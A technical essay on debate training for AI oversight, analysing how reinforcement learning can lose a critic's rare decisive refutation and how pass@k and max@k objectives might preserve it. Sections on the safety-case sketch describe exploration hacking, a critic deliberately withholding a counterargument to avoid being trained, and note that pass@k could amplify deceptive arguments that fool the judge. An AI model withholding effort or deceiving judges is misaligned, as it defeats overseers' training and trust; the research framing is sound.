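# Pass@k and set-level rewards for preserving diverse arguments in debate training

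## How debate training can lose a winning refutation

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. One model, the proposer, gives an answer, and a second, the critic, argues that it is wrong. A judge, usually a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Reinforcement learning then makes each debater more likely to argue in the ways that won. The hope is that once a critic points out a mistake, a judge can recognise it even if they could not have found it alone.

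This works only if the critic points out the flaw. A language model samples its output, so the same prompt yields different critiques, and the one that would refute a flawed answer may appear once in a hundred tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each critique separately, and can lead the model to stop producing such a rare one before it has earned much reward. Several research groups have proposed objectives that score a batch of responses together, by the best response or by their variety, and these might keep rare refutations available. But the groups tested them mostly on mathematics, code and small simulated environments, so their effect on debate is largely inferred.

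### The game and its assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original game. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide by following a single line of argument to its end, without surveying everything relevant to holidays, provided that each agent made the best available move at every step.

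Their case for honesty rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They motivate it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the judge, the proposer chooses a statement x and the critic chooses a reply y. The proposer can win on question q exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there is some x that H accepts whatever the critic replies. With more rounds, the formula grows longer and the game can settle much harder questions.

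The "for all y" assumes a perfect critic, one that finds a refutation whenever one exists. An answer that survives such a critic has no refutation that the judge would accept. A real critic tries only the replies it writes. If a refutation exists and the critic doesn't write it, the proposer wins with a false answer, and training teaches it to give that answer again. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies. They separately hope that gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither debater could improve on alone. They also worry that agents might become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to it when it returns.

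### How training treats a rare critique

A model's policy is the probability distribution over responses that it defines for a given prompt. The usual training objective, the mean-reward objective, is the expected reward J of a single sampled response. Policy-gradient methods increase it using this identity:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that makes y more likely. The factor r(y) − b is the advantage. Training makes a response more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

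Training can't average over every possible response, so it samples a group for each prompt, often eight or sixteen, and averages over those. The resulting estimate varies from group to group, and the baseline b reduces this variance. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response with a nonzero reward, even a mediocre one. Subtracting a typical reward removes much of the noise without changing the average estimate, because the terms ∇log π(y) average to zero. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) gives the estimator for sets of responses, with the expected score as the baseline; with one response per set, it reduces to the formula above. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which takes the group's average reward as the baseline and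 divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the proposer has given an answer with a fatal flaw, and the critic can make only three critiques. The judge scores each critique from 0 to 1. The critic receives the score, and the proposer receives one minus the score.

| Critique | Probability | Judge score | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: a vague complaint | 0.90 | 0 | −0.058 |
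| M: a minor real flaw | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| R: the decisive refutation | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.009 |

The critic's expected score is 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.064, so the proposer scores 0.936 on average for an answer that would score zero against a good critic. The exact gradient of the mean reward with respect to a response's logit (the raw number that the model turns into a probability) is the response's probability times its advantage, which is the gap between its score and the expected score. For M that is 0.09 × 0.536, or about 0.048. For R it is 0.01 × 0.936, or about 0.009. R has the larger advantage, but M's gradient is about five times as large because M is nine times as common. One gradient step of size 1 takes M from 9% to 9.9% and R from 1% to 1.06%.

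This effect alone would only delay R. R's gradient stays positive as long as the expected score is below 1, while M's shrinks towards zero as M takes over and the expected score approaches 0.6. With exact gradients and unlimited training steps, R would eventually win, but it could take a long time. If M had reached 94%, with G at 5% and R still at 1%, the gradient on M's logit would still be nearly six times the gradient on R's. Actual training also has to estimate the gradients from groups of sampled arguments.

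### The arithmetic of groups

The chance that a group of eight contains R at least once is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. M appears in 53% of groups. In about 43% of groups, which are nearly all of those without M, every critique is G, so every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. When R appears, its logit typically gets a push of about 0.1. The push on R is therefore small on average but has high variance, because R gets a large push in about one group in thirteen and none in the rest.

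The critic needs about 298 samples on this prompt, or a little over 37 groups, to have a 95% chance of seeing R at least once. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, made 20 passes over their training problems with eight samples each time, or 160 samples per problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) On that schedule, R would never appear in training for one in five prompts like this one, even if its probability held steady at 1%.

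R's probability can also fall when R is not drawn. Suppose that at a later stage M has 90%, G has 9% and R still has 1%, and a group contains seven Ms and one G. With the group average as the baseline, M's logit rises by 0.066, G's falls by the same amount and R's does not change. Because M was already much more common than G, its gain outweighs G's loss, and R's probability drops to about 0.95% to keep the total at one.

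No objective of this family can directly reinforce a response that the critic never samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that policy-gradient methods learn only from what the current model generates. A set-level objective, which scores several sampled responses together, can make far better use of the 7.7% of groups that contain R by changing the advantages of the responses in them, but it cannot assign R an advantage in the other groups.

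Training can still change R's probability indirectly. If training gave each G a fixed penalty of −1 instead of comparing it with the group average, a group of eight Gs would lower G's probability and free some for everything else. R's probability would rise, but M's would rise nine times as much, because the freed probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to what they already have. Training on other prompts can also affect R, because all prompts share the same parameters. A critic that learns to find decisive errors in easy answers may get better at finding them in hard ones, or it may learn a habit on the easy ones that makes R less likely.

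### Does this happen to real models?

Researchers have mostly studied problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 0 or 1. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples succeeds. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, and pass@256 shows whether it can still reach a solution at all. A correct response with a probability of 1% adds only one percentage point to pass@1 but appears at least once in 92% of sets of 256 samples.

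Yue and colleagues tested base models of up to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

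They also checked whether the gap had a simple explanation or fix. They read the reasoning behind 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and 24 had at least one sound solution, so lucky guessing does not seem to explain the base models' successes. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's did not close the gap. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the base model still did better at large k.

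*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines which prompts account for the loss. On an olympiad-level test, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 barely changed, going from 69.1% to 68.3%. But pass@256 dropped by 39 points on what Zhou calls boundary prompts, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time in one try but has a better than 40% chance of solving in 256. R at 1% would put our flawed answer in this class. Zhou's explanation is that a group in which every sample fails has zero advantages, so it reinforces nothing. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts change the shared parameters, and the rare solution can become less likely before any group samples it. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the tables count 654 lost prompts among the boundary ones and only about 200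 among all prompts, which cannot both be right for the same set.

A different experiment more closely resembles the choice between M and R. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with many correct solutions and used a program to record which solution each response used. They then measured how often two correct responses to the same problem used different solutions. Training a 3-billion-parameter model made this less frequent in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one of the training methods. They also show that as a solution becomes rare, its expected contribution to the gradient approaches zero. All correct solutions earned the same reward in this experiment, whereas R outscores M, so the rare response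 should fare somewhat better in debate training. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were also highly concentrated. On one set of graph-colouring problems, all its answers were correct, but eight tries gave only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Without a version of that model from before its reinforcement learning, though, we can't tell how much of this the training caused.

Two smaller results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a base model could solve, within 64 samples, all 29 problems that the model had got right only after training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own text except at the roughly 4% of positions where the trained model preferred a different next token. This hybrid kept 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of 120 competition problems within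 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in reliability seems possible without losing variety.

Narrowing is not inevitable, and the evidence against the strong version of that claim has grown. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an artificial grammar in which they could check every step. Of 64 problems too long to solve by the ordinary steps within the output limit, the starting model solved four in 1,024 tries, and none from the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to compress several steps into one valid shortcut and to reuse these shortcuts. They found a similar effect in a pretrained language model simplifying logic circuits. By this indirect route, the model used what it learned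 from problems it could sometimes solve to solve problems it previously could not. A critic might conceivably build R the same way, from parts it learned by winning easier debates.

Yuan and colleagues suggest how both sides could be right. They found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. But a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell and the gain was hidden. Much of that loss came with little improvement in pass@1. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no observed success, using fixed penalties so that failed groups still provided a training signal, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

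Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a case without narrowing. As a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school arithmetic, its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. This is a real but mild counterexample. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems. Their first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, and pass@1 rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little sharpening that could have caused narrowing.

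Most of these experiments support the claim that standard training on small groups often loses correct responses that were rare to begin with, which is the claim that matters for R. The broader claim, that reinforcement learning can only reshuffle what a model already does, looks too strong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* concludes that problems with no successful sample need some outside structure before a model can learn from rewards. However, none of these studies trained a critic against a proposer. In a debate, the judge gives graded and fallible scores and the proposer keeps changing its answers, so these effects may differ in size.

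### Exploration guarantees

The missing refutation is also a problem for anyone who wants to rely on debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. The argument rests on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game, debaters at that equilibrium are mostly honest, continued training keeps them honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain. The first claim fails if the critic has settled on M when R would have won.

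To close this gap, the sketch requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing high reward from strategies they haven't explored. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get one, and they call this a major gap. One of their early ideas is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. If a trusted model does much better with n tries than with one, more training should be able to capture the extra reward.

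In the running example, the best-of-n test works well at the start, when the critic's average score is 0.064 and the best of eight critiques averages 0.37. It works less well once M has taken over. With M at 99% and R at 1%, the average is 0.604 and the best of eight averages 0.63, so the critic looks much like one that has finished learning. Raising the best-of-n score to 0.98 would take about 298 samples, and if R's probability had fallen to one in ten thousand, even the best of 298 would average only 0.61. Best-of-n gives a lower bound on the missed reward, as Buhl and colleagues intend, and the bound is loosest when the refutation is rarest. Running the test on a copy of the critic from before debate training would help if training made R rare, but not if R was always that rare. The judge's errors also affect the test, because the highest-scoring critique may be the one that best fooled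 the judge.

The critic described above misses R by bad luck, which leaves training stuck in a local optimum. The sketch treats this case separately from exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For instance, a critic might withhold a good counterargument because it does not want people to know about it. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main danger, though they describe this as mostly a hunch, and they admit they have no good evidence against training getting stuck by accident either.

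The two failures can look identical in the training record, because R is absent in both, but they need different remedies. If R is missing by chance, its probability is low but does not depend on whether the critic is being observed. Larger groups will eventually sample R, and an objective that rewards it more will then reinforce it more strongly. A critic that is withholding R can keep the probability of R near zero as long as it believes it is in training, so neither more samples nor a higher reward will help much. This is why the sketch specifies a trusted model for the best-of-n test and expects that methods that look inside the network will also be needed.

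## Pass@k Policy Optimization: rewarding a group when any response succeeds

The simplest set-level objective counts a group as a success if any response in it succeeds. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained models directly on pass@k, which researchers had mostly used for evaluation. Their method, PKPO, changes only the rewards. A program scores the n responses to a prompt as usual, a formula converts those scores into new ones, and an ordinary policy-gradient update uses the new scores to train the model.

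### The slope of pass@k

Suppose a single response succeeds with probability p. Then k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k on a prompt is this slope times the gradient of p. Ordinary training on mean reward follows the gradient of p itself, so its slope is 1 everywhere. For k = 8, the slope is 7.46 when p is 1%, 3.83 when p is 10% and 0.06 when p is 50%. It equals 1 when 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, or p ≈ 25.7%. The pass@8 gradient is therefore larger than the ordinary one below that success rate and smaller above it.

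The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 responses all fail, which is the only case where one more success changes the group's outcome.

### Estimating it from a group

Nobody knows p during training, so PKPO estimates pass@k from the group. If c of the n responses succeed, the estimator is

$$\rho(n,c,k) = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the fraction of all subsets of size k that contain at least one success. With one success among eight responses, 35 of the 70 possible subsets of four contain it, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.5. The estimator is unbiased: averaged over many groups, it gives the true pass@k.

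Training needs the gradient too. Walder and Karkhanis show that an unbiased estimate comes from giving each success a reward of k/n and each failure a reward of (k/n)·ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1). For n = 8 and k = 4, the rewards are:

| Successes in the group | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.057 |
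| 4 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the same scale, ordinary training gives a successful response 0.125 and a failed one zero, regardless of how the rest of the group did. PKPO more than doubles this difference when only one response succeeds and reduces it to nearly zero once half the group succeeds. If no response succeeds, both methods give every response zero.

PKPO rewards failures because it credits every member of a subset with the subset's result. In a group of eight with one success, a failure shares 3/7 of its subsets of four with that success, so it earns 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.214. The arithmetic suggests that this reward reduces the gain from succeeding as successes become common, a more modest role than the encouragement to explore that Walder and Karkhanis describe. With the other seven responses fixed, the eighth earns 0.5 if it succeeds. If it fails,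 it earns 0.5 times the share of trios among the other seven that contain a success. The difference is 0.5 times the share of trios that contain no success, and that share averages (1 − p)³. Adding the average difference over all eight responses gives 4(1 − p)³, which is exactly the slope of pass@4.

Rewarding failures indiscriminately does not help. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses. The more they flipped, the worse the model did at both pass@1 and pass@k. In their own training runs, Walder and Karkhanis subtracted a baseline that returns the reward for a failure to zero. This kind of centring matters more when a judge gives graded scores.

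The group must contain at least k responses. The expected value of any quantity computed from n success-or-failure outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so no formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@16 from eight responses. Replacing p with the observed success rate c/n gives a biased estimate, and the bias is large when successes are rare. If p is 1%, this estimate of pass@16 with eight responses averages about 0.07, while the true value is 0.15. Setting n equal to k gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, because the group then contains only one subset of size k.

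### When two critiques both win

If the judge in the running example gives a win or loss instead of a score, the effect of pass@k on R, the decisive refutation, depends on the judge's threshold for a win.

Pass@k has the desired effect when only R persuades the judge. In that case, p is 1% and pass@8 multiplies the ordinary gradient by 7.46. The critic still samples R in only 7.7% of groups of eight, but each of those groups has far more influence on the model.

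If the judge also accepts M, the minor flaw, p starts at 10%. Pass@8 doesn't favour R over M, because the multiplier of 3.83 applies to both, and the gradient on M's logit is still nine times the gradient on R's. With exact gradients and small steps, training on this prompt alone would take the critic through the same series of policies as ordinary training, only at a different speed.

When M has reached 90%, with R still at 1%, p is 91% and the slope is about four ten-millionths, so the prompt has almost no effect on training. This partly helps R, because ordinary training would keep raising M's logit ninety times as fast as R's. A gradient step of size 1 would lower R's probability from 1% to about 0.94%, even though R wins every time the critic uses it. Pass@8 prevents this decline, but it doesn't reinforce R. If updates from other prompts make R less likely, this prompt will produce almost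 no gradient to restore it as long as M keeps winning.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, uses the same two facts to argue against training on pass@k in general: the signal is missing when the model samples no success, and it vanishes when success is common. Yu also analyses a model that has discovered only one of two kinds of correct solution, and argues that training concentrates on that kind while the sampled groups keep missing the other. Yu would keep pass@k as a diagnostic and train on something else.

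The argument seems right for a single prompt. But a language model trains on thousands of prompts with one set of parameters, so changing how much each prompt contributes to the combined update also changes the update's direction. Experiments are needed to show whether this helps.

### What happened in training

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, two open models from 2024, with groups of 16 responses. For mathematics, they trained on MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, and tested on its held-out problems. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval, another such set. They ran each setting with three random seeds. Current models would score far higher on these benchmarks, so the differences between objectives matter more than the absolute scores.

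They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the model's choice of next token random. They tested several bonus sizes and reported only the best, which gave the entropy bonus a slight advantage in the comparison.

| Model and test | Measure | Trained with k = 1 | Trained with k = 8 | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | pass@1 | 22.24 | 20.69 | 20.85 |
| | pass@16 | 42.59 | 48.37 | 43.95 |
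| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | pass@1 | 51.15 | 48.63 | 48.51 |
| | pass@16 | 56.83 | 61.88 | 58.18 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | pass@1 | 37.71 | 35.75 | 35.91 |
| | pass@16 | 60.98 | 71.91 | 65.29 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | pass@1 | 67.38 | 63.57 | 63.91 |
| | pass@16 | 72.84 | 79.33 | 74.31 |

Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4. The standard errors were all below one point, so the pass@16 gains are much larger than the noise, but the smallest pass@1 loss is only about twice its uncertainty. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by about as much and raised pass@16 by much less. The Llama rows also show how narrow ordinary training had made the model, since 15 extra attempts on MATH added fewer than six points.

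As expected, training with a given k produced the best pass@k for k = 2, 4 and 8, on both tests and for both models. However, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its rival objective beat PKPO at pass@16 even when PKPO was optimising pass@16 directly.

The largest gains came on the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Under ordinary training, Gemma2-9B stalled, and it solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once during the run, compared with 84% when trained with k = 8. On held-out puzzles, pass@1 rose from 2% to 27% and pass@16 from 8% to 45%. Llama3.1-8B improved by similar amounts, and the entropy bonus helped neither model much. There was no trade-off in this case, because training on pass@8 also made the model far better at single attempts.

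In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on harder mathematics problems, which it almost never solved even with many attempts. Pass@k training, however, did not make more of these problems solvable, and larger values of k did worse than ordinary training. An entropy bonus also failed and made the model's output increasingly random.

The two results are compatible if the model could occasionally solve the ARC puzzles. A larger multiplier can help a model learn from rare successes before its responses narrow to a few approaches, but it has no effect when every sample fails. Qu and colleagues made progress only by showing the model the opening of a known solution, so that some attempts succeeded. The skill then carried over to the same problems without the hint. A critic might similarly be shown which part of an answer contains the flaw, but this requires someone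 who already knows where the flaw is.

### Why single attempts can get worse

Both objectives reward a higher success rate on every prompt, so the loss at pass@1 needs an explanation. Part of the loss may arise because pass@8 gives almost no credit for raising a success rate from 60% to 90%. A model trained on pass@8 can therefore end up less reliable than one trained on single attempts, even if both improved. Walder and Karkhanis compare trained models with each other, so this effect could account for their results.

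Neglect alone can't explain a model that becomes worse than it was before training. For this, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, proposed an account in February 2026. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. For each prompt x, they define an agreement score a(x), the inner product of that prompt's gradient with the average gradient of pass@1. A negative score means that getting better at x makes the model worse on average. The relation between the two objectives is then

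$$\langle \nabla \text{pass@}k,\ \nabla \text{pass@}1\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\,\big].$$

With k = 1 the right-hand side is the squared length of a gradient, so it can't be negative. With a larger k, the weights shift towards hard prompts. If those prompts have negative scores, the sum can turn negative, and then a step that improves pass@k will reduce pass@1.

Their smallest example has two prompts that look nearly identical to the model but need opposite answers. The model gets one right 86% of the time and the other 10%. Pass@10 gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.88 and the easy one almost none. A single step raised pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowered pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Something similar could happen in debate. A critic may win most of its games by checking arithmetic, while a few hard answers have sound arithmetic and a false premise. If the answers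 look alike, learning to attack the premise could make the critic check arithmetic less often.

Barakat and colleagues looked for this pattern in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using MATH problems that were either very easy or very hard for each model. Hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores and easy ones positive scores, and weighting the problems by the slope of pass@k reversed the sign of the average score. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty made a conflict easier to find. They also computed gradients for only the final hidden layer.

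Barakat and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five separate runs, and tested it on 500 held-out problems that weren't filtered by difficulty. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two gradients started slightly above zero, was negative by step 125, and ended at −0.25. This matches the theory, but the timing alone doesn't prove that interference caused the fall in pass@1. The researchers suggest capping the weights or reducing them for prompts that interfere, but they tested neither remedy. They also acknowledge that one small model and one benchmark can't show how common the problem is.

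*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also found this trade-off when comparing training with k = 2 and k = 4 on a Llama and a Qwen model. For both models, the larger k lowered average pass@1 and raised average pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks.

### Annealing k

Since k can take any value up to n, it can also change during training. Starting with a large k and then lowering it is meant to make the model search widely first and become reliable afterwards. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model at pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested.

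Chen and colleagues had similar success with their own pass@k method. On a collection of logic and number puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@1 of 12.9% with ordinary training and 17.9% with pass@k training. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised it to 30.8%, and the score on cryptography puzzles rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second stage. A 32-billion-parameter model gained much less, reaching 45.2% with ordinary training and 46.8% with the two stages. The benefit seems largest where ordinary training stops improving early.

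For the critic, the timing of the switch matters. If R has become common by then, the second stage can make it reliable. If M is still far ahead and the judge accepts both, the switch brings back the pressure that lowers R's probability. Neither experiment tracked individual solutions through the second stage, so they don't show whether a rare one would survive it.

How much this matters depends on how many attempts the critic gets. Suppose it refutes a certain flawed answer 30% of the time. Its pass@8 is 94%, but if the judge reads only one critique, the proposer still wins with the flawed answer in 70% of games, and training will keep rewarding that answer. The critic therefore needs a high pass@1 if it argues only once per debate. A lower pass@1 is enough if it can submit eight critiques and the judge recognises the good one. On mathematics problems with a known answer, a program can select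 responses by comparing final answers, though it also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

### Pass@k as a reweighting of hard prompts

In all of these results, pass@k training can be described as ordinary training with a different weight on each prompt. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng describe it this way in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (October 2025). They write the weight as k times the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail, and show that many apparently different training methods amount to different choices of weight. These include GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives it a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large, so it does not optimise the plain mean reward either.

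The table compares the weights at four success rates. The last row mixes pass@1 to pass@8 in proportion to 1/k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* relates its objective to such a mixture.

| Objective | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000004 |
| Mixture of pass@1 to pass@8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

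Pass@8 differs from GRPO mainly in that it almost ignores easy prompts; it does not give hard ones an unusually large weight. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their failed runs, that pass@k mostly prevents a model from over-training on problems it can already solve. The mixture avoids the vanishing gradient, which may be why it does better at pass@1. But because it still trains on easy prompts, it would also keep favouring M over R in a debate where both win. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues blended the pass@k advantage with the ordinary one and shifted the blend according to the group's success rate, so that easy prompts keep some influence.

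The reweighting view also leads to a more efficient way of training. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a fixed reference model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that under such a penalty, the best policy for pass@k is also the best policy for ordinary single-response reward, once each prompt's reward is multiplied by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1). Here p\* is the best policy's success rate, which one can calculate in advance from the reference model's success rate. Training then no longer needs groups of k responses. In experiments on mathematics and code, this method matched a direct pass@k method with a fraction of the samples.

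Under their formula, the best policy multiplies the probability of every successful response by the same factor, so if the judge accepts both M and R, M stays nine times as common as R for any k. The KL penalty preserves this ratio. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and the starting policy of the running example as the reference, ordinary training would ideally produce a critic that wins almost every time and uses R in 10% of its critiques. With k = 8, the ideal critic wins only 42% of the time and uses R in about 4% of its critiques. R is rarer at the pass@k optimum because pass@k stops raising the probability of successful responses sooner. In practice, a critic trained on small groups may never get near this optimum and may stop using R during training.

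The advance calculation is also harder to apply to debate. A mathematics problem stays the same throughout training, so one estimate of the reference model's success rate is enough. But the critic's prompt includes the proposer's answer, which changes as the proposer learns, so a weight calculated for earlier answers could be quite wrong for later ones.

A more serious difficulty is that a low success rate in mathematics means the right answer is hard to find, but in debate it can also mean that the proposer is right. Suppose the critic beats correct answers 2% of the time, purely through the judge's mistakes, and beats flawed answers 50% of the time. Pass@8 gives the correct answers a weight of 6.9 and the flawed ones 0.06, a ratio of about 111 to 1. The critic's training would then concentrate on the prompts where the only way to win is to mislead the judge. Training the critic only on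 answers known to be wrong would avoid this, and capping the weights would limit it. Without some such safeguard, pass@k could make rare deceptive arguments common, because it gives more weight to rare wins whether or not the winning argument is valid.

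## MaxPO: rewarding the best judge score in a group

Pass@k uses only wins and losses, so if a judge accepts both M and R, the reward doesn't favor R. Graded scores can fix this. For example, several judges could vote on each critique, and the critic's score would be the share of votes it wins. The reward for a group of k critiques can then be the highest score in the group, and max@k is the expected value of that reward. When every score is 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k.

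In the running example a critique scores 0, 0.6 or 1, so max@8 splits into two parts:

$$\text{max@}8 = 0.6\,\Pr(\text{some critique scores at least }0.6) + 0.4\,\Pr(\text{some critique scores }1).$$

At the start this is 0.6 × 0.570 + 0.4 × 0.077, or 0.37. Each probability is a pass@8 with its own threshold and slope. Once M is common, the group almost always reaches 0.6, so the slope of the first term falls to nearly zero. The second term, for scoring 1, still has a success rate of 1% and a slope of 7.46. Max@k can therefore distinguish M from R when pass@k can't.

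Graded scores can make a large difference even without rewarding the group's maximum. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, once rewarding only programs that passed every test and once rewarding the share of tests passed. On held-out contest problems, the all-or-nothing reward cut pass@1 from 21.1% to 9.2%, while the graded reward raised it to 25.7%. Pass@128 still fell from 54.1% to 51.6% under the graded reward, so grading alone didn't stop the narrowing. The share of tests passed is the closest measure in this literature to a share of votes won, though test results are repeatable and votes on a critique may not be.

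### Expected improvement

The policy gradient of the group's best score is

$$\nabla\,\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j r_j \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big].$$

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, turn this into a weight for each response separately. Let W be the best score among the other k − 1 responses. W does not depend on response i, so it can serve as a baseline for that response without changing the average gradient. If response i is the best of the group, the best score minus W is its margin over the runner-up. Otherwise the difference is zero. Averaging over the possible companions gives

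$$\nabla\,\text{max@}k = k\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big], \qquad s(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r(y)-W,\,0)\big].$$

The expected improvement s(y) is the average gain that y brings over the best of k − 1 other responses. The gradient on a response's logit is k times the response's probability times the amount by which its expected improvement exceeds the policy's average.

At the start, the other seven critiques are all Gs with probability 0.9⁷, or 47.8%. An M raises the group's best score only in that case, by 0.6, so its expected improvement is 0.287. An R raises it by 1 in the same case and by 0.4 when the best of the other critiques is an M, so its expected improvement is 0.660. The table gives the gradients for this policy and for a later one in which M dominates.

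| Stage | Critique | Probability | Expected improvement, k = 8 | Max@8 gradient on logit | Mean-reward gradient on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | G | 0.90 | 0 | −0.233 | −0.058 |
| | M | 0.09 | 0.287 | 0.183 | 0.048 |
| | R | 0.01 | 0.660 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Later | G | 0.09 | 0 | −0.003 | −0.050 |
| | M | 0.90 | about 0 | −0.027 | 0.045 |
| | R | 0.01 | 0.373 | 0.030 | 0.0045 |

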